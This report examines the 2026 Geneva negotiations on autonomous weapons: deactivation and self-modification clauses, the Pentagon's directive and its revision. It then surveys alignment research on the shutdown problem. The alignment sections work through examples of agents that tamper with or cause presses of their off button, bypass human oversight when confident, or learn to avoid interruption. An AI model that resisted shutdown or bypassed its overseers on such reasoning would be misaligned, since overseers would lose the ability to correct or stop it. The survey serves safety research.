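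The six governments and the ICRC are closer on predictability. The six governments wrote that developers should build weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control, as distinction and proportionality require. The ICRC would prohibit a weapon that lacks this property, whereas the six made it a design goal in a non-binding document. Even that commitment may have weakened. According to a Washington Post report summarised in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), American and Russian diplomats pushed in September 2026 to delete from the GGE's text a requirement that systems work predictably.

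The six governments called for human judgement suited to the context, made in good faith on the information available at the time. Judgement is easier to exercise than control. A commander can exercise judgement by studying the area and deciding that an attack would be lawful, then launch a weapon that nobody can recall. Whether anyone still has control at that point is at best debatable.

Russia goes further than the United States in rejecting new rules. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate said there was no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions and described autonomous weapons as a way to reduce harm in war. Russia accepted that human control is important for complying with IHL, but said states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control" themselves. In its 2022 paper, Russia relied on legal training, legal advisers and its forces'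 own manual. It asked commanders to take account of the situation while ensuring that their troops carried out their combat tasks "unconditionally" and within the law.

Existing law has the advantage of covering every weapon, including ones that no drafter has thought of. A ban based on today's technology might one day forbid a weapon that spares more civilians than a tired soldier would. Russia, India and Turkey hold that existing rules govern the use of autonomous weapons, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. But the general rules do not settle how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision, so each army can decide for itself. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

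The United States and Russia both favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. The United States has had its own guidelines for 14 years.

### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) bans no category of autonomous weapon. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive, numbered 3000.09, in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to a March primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026).

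CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the department's policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack. The 2023 text doesn't use it either. People often assume that the directive requires one anyway, and a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

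The directive's main rule on ending an attack applies to the weapon's own behaviour. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A loitering munition could satisfy this rule by using a clock and a navigation system to end its attack after an hour or at the edge of its search area. It would not need a radio, so an operator who realised after twenty minutes that the weapon was diving at a school bus might have no way to stop it.

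The directive also requires controls to include "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", but it does not specify that these must work after launch. For weapons that use AI, the department must also follow its principle that AI should be "governable", which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to a general requirement for an off switch, but it does not specify whether a person or the system itself should deactivate the weapon.

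The directive sets a stricter requirement for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. This covers the capacity to intervene in time as well as the means of termination. But an American autonomous weapon does not have to be operator-supervised. Supervision mainly serves to exempt a weapon from senior review, and only when the weapon attacks objects and defends a base, ship or vehicle against a fast or massed attack. The close-in guns on warships fit this description.

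Most other autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within its intended limits and that its safety features resist tampering. Department lawyers must also have reviewed it. The tank-hunting missile would go through this process because the directive does not treat "a particular model of tank" as a target that an operator has selected. A drifting mine would be exempt because the directive excludes all mines.

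The testing rules also cover learning. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and a weapon whose algorithms have changed substantially since approval needs a new review. Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. These rules suit software that engineers update between missions, but they are harder to apply to a swarm that changes its tactics during an attack, because an under secretary cannot approve the new version before the swarm uses it.

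These rules are strict as written, but they are one department's policy. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and the department can rewrite the directive at any time.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days later, and required a new review every year. The memorandum generally aims to speed up the use of AI, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

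"Controllability" here means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. This covers more than an off switch, since it includes noticing the problem and allows for remedies short of stopping the system. "Steerability" means the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. This is closer to alignment researchers' concerns than anything in the Geneva proposals discussed here, which mostly deal with what a weapon does rather than the objectives it pursues.

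Under the memorandum, it must also be impossible for any company or adversary to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The government wants systems that its own commanders can stop but nobody else can, including the manufacturer. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against the AI developer Anthropic after it refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

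Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rapid rewrite would weaken the safeguards. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened their testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", but this overstates the rule, which a timer can satisfy.

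The deadline passed, and Tan reported that the government had still not published a new version by late September. None seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without publishing it. The January 2023 directive remains the latest public version.

### Is an off switch a condition of legality?

China would ban a weapon that cannot be terminated only if it also had four other characteristics. The ICRC comes closer to making termination a legal requirement in its own right. The treaty it wants would include timely deactivation among the binding limits on weapons that neither of its proposed bans covers. The positions of Chile and Mexico could indirectly lead to a similar rule if states agreed that humans cannot control a weapon nobody can recall. So could Protocol VI's standard of "meaningful" control.

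France and Germany treat deactivation as good practice, except for weapons where it is not feasible. In the United States, it is covered by a Defense Department directive. American officers must follow the directive, but a weapon that violates it is not unlawful for that reason alone. Russia leaves the question to each state.

This caution by governments is understandable. Nobody can recall an artillery shell or a bullet, and a ban on every weapon that cannot be stopped after firing would outlaw most of what armies use. But a shell lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire, while a loitering weapon may search for hours as civilians come and go. A commander who cannot stop the weapon cannot carry out the existing duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful. The case for requiring an off switch therefore grows stronger the longer a weapon can search for targets, and only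 the ICRC's combination of time limits and deactivation clearly reflects this.

The table compares how each actor uses the ability to terminate and three other tests.

| Actor | Ability to terminate | Learning | Predictability of effects | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Its absence is one of five conditions for a ban | Learning beyond expectations is another of the five | No separate test | Absence of human control is another of the five |
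| France, Germany and partners | Good practice, where feasible | Human approval for major changes to the mission | No separate ban | Ban only if completely outside human control |
| ICRC | Binding limit on permitted weapons | Covered if it makes effects unpredictable | Ban if people cannot foresee the effects | Limits on use to preserve it, and a ban on targeting people |
| Sponsors of Protocol VI | Only as part of "meaningful" control | No separate ban | No separate ban | Ban if outside meaningful human control |
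| Chile and Mexico | Only as part of human control | Covered if it makes effects unpredictable | Ban if people cannot foresee the effects | Ban if humans cannot control the weapon |
| United States | Department policy | New tests and review after major changes | Non-binding design goal | "Appropriate levels", as department policy |
| Russia | Each state decides | No separate test | No separate test | Human control, in a form each state chooses |

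## What became of the shutdown and learning clauses in the Geneva text?

In December 2025, the GGE's rolling text had one clause on deactivating autonomous weapons and another on weapons that change their own instructions. Governments argued over the text for nine more months. UNODA (2026) lists a new version on 5 June 2026, a draft report on 7 July and a revised draft on 3 September. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September.

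### The December text

The GGE on LAWS put its rules on use in the third of five boxes, starting with the prohibitions. Nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. Nobody may aim one at civilians or use one whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. States must also not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures.

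The shutdown and learning clauses are in paragraph 7 of the box, which lists measures through which states "should" ensure the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" that paragraph 6 calls necessary for complying with the law. Under measure 7C, a system should not be able to significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Under measure 7D, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" it should have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

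"Should" makes both measures recommendations. The drafters wrote "it is prohibited" and "shall" elsewhere in the same box, so they presumably chose the weaker word on purpose. An army could use a weapon with no receiver and still comply with the prohibitions, provided it could anticipate and limit the weapon's effects. The lack of an off switch would make the weapon unlawful only if it left the army unable to limit those effects.

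The words "and/or" weaken 7D further. The tank-hunting missile with no radio could satisfy it with a timer that disarms the warhead after twenty minutes. The missile would then have a means of termination that no person could use. A commander who noticed a mistake after five minutes could not stop the missile during the remaining fifteen. The phrase "in a timely manner" concerns people's capacity to intervene in time, but a state that chose the timer could ignore it. The clause also does not address whether a system stops when ordered to.

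The scope of measure 7C depends on what counts as a mission parameter, which the text does not define. The term presumably covers the types of target, the area and the duration, since the preceding measure limits all three. On that reading, a drone that enlarged its own search area would breach 7C, but one that taught itself to recognise tanks from new angles might not, even if it began to mistake tractors for tanks. China's "evolution" criterion depends on whether the machine exceeds human expectations, whereas 7C depends on whether a human intervened in the change.

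### Which weapons the text covers

These clauses apply only to weapons that fit the characterisation of an autonomous weapon in paragraph 25 of the report. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari quotes the adopted version, which describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without operator intervention, resulting in loss of life. A weapon can fit this characterisation whether or not anyone can recall it and whether or not it learns.

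On the afternoon of 4 September, before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood this paragraph. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, so the weapon's purpose and primary function are irrelevant. A loitering munition that could find and strike a target without its operator would therefore probably still fit the characterisation, even if it had an abort link. Under China's 2022 definition, by contrast, it was doubtful that such a weapon was autonomous, because the operator could intervene.

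The reference to loss of life was a late addition. Greece and Israel had wanted the words "lethal force" in the paragraph, while Belgium feared that those words would exclude cyber and less-than-lethal weapons. A subparagraph limits the effect of this reference by keeping a weapon in the category even when an army uses it only to damage objects or cause injury.

The chair also replaced the June draft's description of the components as "functionally integrated" with "operating together". Sari illustrates the old phrase with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they might well be "operating together". In a network of sensors and launchers, the components that make up the weapon could change from one attack to the next. This could complicate a deactivation clause, because an operator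 has to know what to switch off.

Paragraph 25 excludes a system when the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. "Enemy tanks" in general would be a category, and the chair confirmed that a weapon that chooses within a category is still autonomous. The tank-hunting missile therefore counts as autonomous.

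Brazil and Ireland thought the exclusion was too broad. According to the United Nations transcript for 31 August, Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer the weapon operates. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operator had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. China objected to an early version of this condition that referred to the moment of engagement. Its delegate said that since the First World War armies have had weapons that activate passively, whose operators cannot know that moment in advance. China argued that requiring them to know it would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. But without some time limit, a drone sent after one particular convoy could search for it all day, with no way to recall it, and still fall outside the definition.

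### Moving the word "human"

Paragraph 36 of the July draft contained the measures on control. Human Rights Watch, in a statement on 1 September, listed them as a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The draft still used the phrase "human judgment and control" and made clear that this did not mean constant direct control.

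In August the chair suggested reordering the phrase to "control and human judgment". After this change, "human" described only "judgment". On 1 September the chair told delegates that some of them found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The United States welcomed this. Its delegate said the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and that weapons had contained automated control measures for decades. Britain, too, regarded human mechanisms as only one part of the controls a weapon might need. Portugal replied that people could read the new phrase as allowing control without a human in the loop. Pakistan thought it encouraged the idea that a machine could control itself.

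The chair tried to reassure them with a second sentence, under which human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that it will comply with IHL. Norway was uncomfortable with this condition because it suggested that one decision before activation was enough, although the law requires constant care and a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could make the determination in good faith and regard its duty as done, regardless of its power to restrain the weapon afterwards.

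Ireland proposed an alternative under which people could exercise control directly or indirectly, but would have to retain "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Of the proposals made that day, this was probably the closest to a requirement that people be able to intervene in time. The aim was to prevent a single decision before launch from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Ireland said it did not mean constant direct control.

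Singapore doubted that this was feasible for air defence. Finland objected more generally that every weapon has a point of no return, according to the UN transcript of the afternoon session. After that point no person can abort the attack, but an autonomous weapon's onboard software still can. This is an advantage over an artillery shell, but it leaves the decision to stop with the software, which would have no basis for aborting if it had mistaken a bus for a tank.

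Norway answered that the Irish wording required only that people can apply their judgement to the system whenever the law calls for it, not that a person supervise the weapon at every moment. Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, which the debate had confused. Care is a standard of conduct that a diligent commander can meet with any weapon, while capacity is an ability to act that depends partly on the machine.

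The chair also proposed dropping a limit on the number of engagements a weapon can carry out on its own. Such a limit can work as an automatic stop. A drone restricted to two attacks has to wait for a new authorisation before the third, even if its radio has failed. Norway, Ireland, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted to keep the limit for reasons like this. Türkiye said it was poorly suited to operations with several coordinated platforms, and Italy worried that armies would respond by building more weapons.

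### Why some states resisted continuous control

Israel said that pairing "human judgment and control" as a single concept strongly suggested ongoing control over a weapon's operation. It argued that people can exercise judgment earlier, when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. It also opposed the condition that humans determine the legality of each use, because this seemed to contradict the idea of indirect control.

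The chair's August wording on self-modification ruled out substantial changes to a weapon's parameters unless a human made or authorised them. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because a system might lawfully update itself within preset limits without anyone's involvement at the time. A drone that enlarged its own search area without approval would breach the chair's wording, but it would breach Israel's only if the result was unlawful, and nobody might be able to check that until after the attack.

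Türkiye's main concern was jamming. An earlier draft had applied the self-modification clause only while a weapon was active in an operational context, and Türkiye wanted that limit back. Its delegate said that a weapon must keep enough autonomy to defend itself, navigate safely and finish its mission when communications are poor or under attack. This is a serious argument, because an enemy could disable any weapon that had to wait for permission over a jammed radio. But it is an odd argument for the earlier wording, because the clause would still have applied during operations, when jamming happens. It better supports Türkiye's second suggestion, to let a human authorise the later use of a modified system instead of each modification.

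Türkiye also asked the chair to restore the sentence that human control need not be constant and direct. It agreed that human control was valuable as policy but did not accept that customary IHL requires it. The United States likewise regarded control and judgement as parts of complying with IHL rather than as legal standards. Its delegate found it difficult to see why following the rules on attacks would always require the clauses on self-modification and deactivation.

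China had reservations about both clauses, although its own proposed ban includes the inability to terminate a weapon and the weapon's "evolution" among its five characteristics. It objected that the self-modification clause might lead to constant human control and would rule out reliable human authorisation of changes after activation. On deactivation, it proposed that "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed" when autonomous weapons are developed. Its delegate pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically once they lose their connection.

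"As needed" is hard to reconcile with China's 2022 paper, which says people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. It fits better with the paper's narrow ban, which does not cover any weapon that has a stop command. China may have wanted each state to decide which weapons need an off switch.

Other governments defended the clauses. Italy supported the self-modification clause as a limit on AI systems that learn after activation and could change the parameters a human had entered. It also wanted to keep the deactivation clause as additional protection. Cuba proposed adding an "effective capacity for human intervention, correction or deactivation". The ICRC argued that the measures were already a minimum. The deactivation clause required only that a user be able to switch the weapon off.

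### What paragraph 36 finally contains

Just before the group adopted its report, Türkiye put its interpretation of paragraph 36D on record. In Türkiye's view, the clause allows a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, including to protect itself and to navigate. Türkiye added that the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

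If this interpretation is right, 36D was the clause on self-modification at that point. Three days earlier, self-modification had been third on the list of measures and deactivation fourth, so delegates had either reordered the list or added to it. The chair then suspended the public meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a conference run past its deadline. Delegates were to reconvene in another room at half past seven to finish the report.

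The public transcripts end before the adoption, so they do not show whether the clauses on deactivation and self-modification both survived in the final paragraph 36, or what their final wording was.

There is some evidence that the self-modification clause was left out of the report, since France said at the preparatory meeting the following week that the report omitted limits of this kind. If France was right, negotiators removed the clause, or most of it, within hours of Türkiye explaining what it meant. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained at the same meeting that "important paragraphs" had gone and that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

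There is less evidence on deactivation. The chair told the meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and human judgement and includes "relevant measures", but did not name them. Human Rights Watch did not list deactivation among the main losses. This is slight evidence that some version of the clause survived, but that version could be as weak as the one China proposed.

### The last night

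Human Rights Watch did list substantial losses. The final report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and development of weapons. It also applies only IHL, whereas the draft referred to international law more generally. The organisation blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

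IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the Washington Post's account of the final day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, after the UN switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries had. The diplomats removed the wording on predictability, reliability and ethics, as well as a provision that would have required humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks.

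The predictability requirement was added after the rolling text of December 2025. By July, paragraph 39(c) of the draft report required that the functions a weapon uses to identify, select and engage targets be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this essential to making human control meaningful. The December text already mentioned ethical considerations, in the measure on the chain of command.

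Without paragraph 39(c), the report still limits unpredictable weapons to some extent. The draft retained paragraph 32 on the last afternoon, and the July version of that paragraph banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The chair said that the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects. But the deletion removed the requirement that was easier to check before use, because engineers can test in advance whether a weapon functions predictably, while a commander anticipates its effects for a particular attack.

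The December text required states to take the prohibitions and measures into account in design and development as well as in use. Dropping the references to design and development may matter more for off switches, because the people who build a missile decide whether it has a receiver and how its software treats an order to stop. A commander cannot change either once the missile is in flight.

Even the surviving clauses bind no one. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. It also restated its view that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By its count, 76 states, including 70 parties to the convention, supported starting them.

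### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of the parties still backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank.

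By Thursday evening, the draft's operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the convention is already a framework with protocols attached. During the night, the supporters of a treaty also gave up the protocol, first for an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then for one with binding and non-binding elements.

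At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The text now left open whether the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates had heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

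Under the resulting mandate, the GGE will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, it will then recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the mandate as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

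The Swiss view has some support in the earlier mandates. The parties had already used "elaborate" in 2021, when they asked the group to elaborate "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to another United Nations document. The group's task has now grown from measures to elements to an instrument, though the verb is no stronger than it was five years ago.

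Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" is probably the greater setback. It describes the two-tier approach and comes almost word for word from the convention's full title, which refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". The group may still draft both tiers, but the mandate no longer commits it to either. A voluntary list of good practices, including deactivation "as needed", would also count as an instrument.

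Any delegation can reopen what remains of the September text before the end of 2028, and can block whatever replaces it. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted in September would be enough to call a negotiating conference under Article 8, which requires 65, but they would have to be willing to do so over the objections of Russia and the United States.

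## How does alignment theory define a system that accepts shutdown?

The Geneva drafts left open whether a weapon would obey an order to stop. Alignment researchers usually assume a working shutdown button and try to define compliance mathematically. They describe a machine that pursues goals as an agent with preferences, where preferring one option to another means only that the agent reliably chooses it. The problem is to find preferences that lead a capable agent to stop when someone presses the button, without interfering with the button itself.

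### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function, which scores every outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected score (the probability-weighted average). They want the button because they don't fully trust this function. They have a second function that rewards shutting down, and they need to combine the two.

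The combined function must meet five requirements, which define the shutdown problem precisely. The agent must stop when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue the programmers' original function.

A designer could give an agent a fixed score for shutting down on command, but the right score is hard to choose. For example, an agent might expect to score 10 if it keeps working and 4 if it shuts down, with an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected score is 7 if it leaves the button alone. If it gives up one point of work to tamper with the button, and this cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score rises to 8.5, so it tampers. A shutdown score of 16 gives the agent a reason to make a press more likely instead. Its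 expected score is then 13 if it leaves the button alone, but 15.3 if it gives up a point of work to make a press 90% likely. With a shutdown score of exactly 10, neither kind of interference raises its expected score.

### Utility indifference

The score of 10 works only until the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery and can suddenly expect 100 from carrying on, it has a reason to protect itself again. Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of the 2015 paper, had proposed a technique called utility indifference that keeps the two scores level. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

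correction = E[normal utility if nobody presses] − E[shutdown utility if somebody presses]

E is the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for the work it will not do, which removes the incentive to prevent a button press. Subtracting the second term removes the incentive to cause one. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up anything, however small, to change the chance of a press.

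The design still fails the requirement about building other agents. Suppose the agent is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site, and it can save a moment's work by leaving out the code that responds to the stop button. If someone later presses the button and the machines keep running, the agent's shutdown utility is very low, but the correction fully offsets the expected loss. The agent therefore won't do even that little extra work to make the machines stoppable.

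The agent can also have an incentive to cause its own shutdown. For example, suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected utility without a press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent the same amount after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

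Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but they were less hopeful about the building site. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a later variant, causal indifference, that does better. It removes the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction but still gives it reasons to be ready to follow the instruction and to avoid building agents that won't follow it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for modifying any goal to meet every requirement except the one about new agents, which an extension addresses.

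*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version of the compensation that is calculated only once the agent has reached the point where someone might press the button. Under this version, the agent may still have an incentive to avoid reaching that point.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no incentive to keep its off button working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes conditions under which an agent would benefit from leaving people in charge of the switch. The agent should be trying to do what a human wants, be unsure what that is, and treat the human's decision as evidence of it.

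In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, but the robot doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass the switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and letting the human decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows U and, if rational, allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

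If the robot defers, the result is therefore U when U is positive and 0 when it isn't, which is max(U, 0). If the robot decides alone, it has to choose before it knows U. The best it can do is to act when the expected value of U is positive and switch itself off otherwise. The gain from deferring is the difference:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's decision gives the robot free information, which can't leave a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

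Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to U = +10 and 0.1 to U = −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 9 − 2 = 7. If it defers, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 9. Deferring therefore gains 2, even though the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 90%.

If the human errs with probability e, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one, the value of deferring falls to 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. When e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, this value drops below 7 and the robot does better to bypass the switch.

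A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring. If it knows that U is +10, acting is worth 10 and so is deferring to a human who never errs, but any chance of human error makes deferring worse. As the robot becomes more confident, it has reason to tolerate fewer human mistakes. If it learns enough to raise the probability of the good outcome from 0.9 to 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a human who errs with probability e is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. It should then bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time.

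Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, the gain from deferring is one product minus another. The first is the variance of that belief multiplied by a measure of how well the human's choices track U. The second is the size of the expected value of U multiplied by the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

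It is not always bad for a robot to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child should not be given an off switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw. It is desirable if the robot is right that the human is mistaken, but people need an off switch mainly for cases in which the robot is wrong.

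*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve a human's interests, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. Soares and colleagues had earlier doubted that uncertainty would be enough. Their example is an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people, because uncertainty helps only if the agent considers it possible that it should stop.

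The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything relevant. It finds that the robot will sometimes avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly answer these worries by advising designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

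### Learning despite interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outdoors therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although carrying boxes is the more important job.

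Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour, not as part of its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns, which means its own behaviour must converge on what would be best if it were never interrupted again.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will take the best available action next. The actions people force on the agent don't affect that assumption, so Q-learning qualifies under the usual mathematical conditions. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions can distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the agent's own policy during interruptions.

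For the proofs to hold, a press of the button must take effect only with some probability while the agent is learning, and that probability must rise towards 1 over time. If every press worked from the start, the agent might never explore the situations in which people interrupt it. An unreliable button may be tolerable while a warehouse robot is training, but people may most need to interrupt a system early on, when it has learned little.

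*The Veto Variable* (2026) objects that the guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and only in the limit, so it doesn't cover an arbitrary agent already in use. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great capability doesn't rule out safe interruptibility. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be safely interruptible, and developers now commonly use such methods to train language models.

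This approach resembles utility indifference. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, and Soares and colleagues proved that an indifferent agent acts as if nobody will press its shutdown button. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to prepare for it. Orseau and Armstrong recognised that a robot due to be switched off at 2 a.m. every night should finish or secure its work beforehand, and they thought this might need a completely different solution.

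### Thornley's theorems

The theorems in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) apply even to agents that don't maximise a utility function, as long as their choices meet some fairly ordinary conditions. One is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead.

The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The proof's most debatable condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering and is indifferent to tampering itself.

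An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but a second theorem shows that useful agents will rarely lack a preference. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If the agent is exactly indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make the agent prefer that option.

Thornley's example is an agent that prefers discovering more facts to discovering fewer. It might discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. The agent can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of these pairs. In each of the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one length of life to the other, which could give it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

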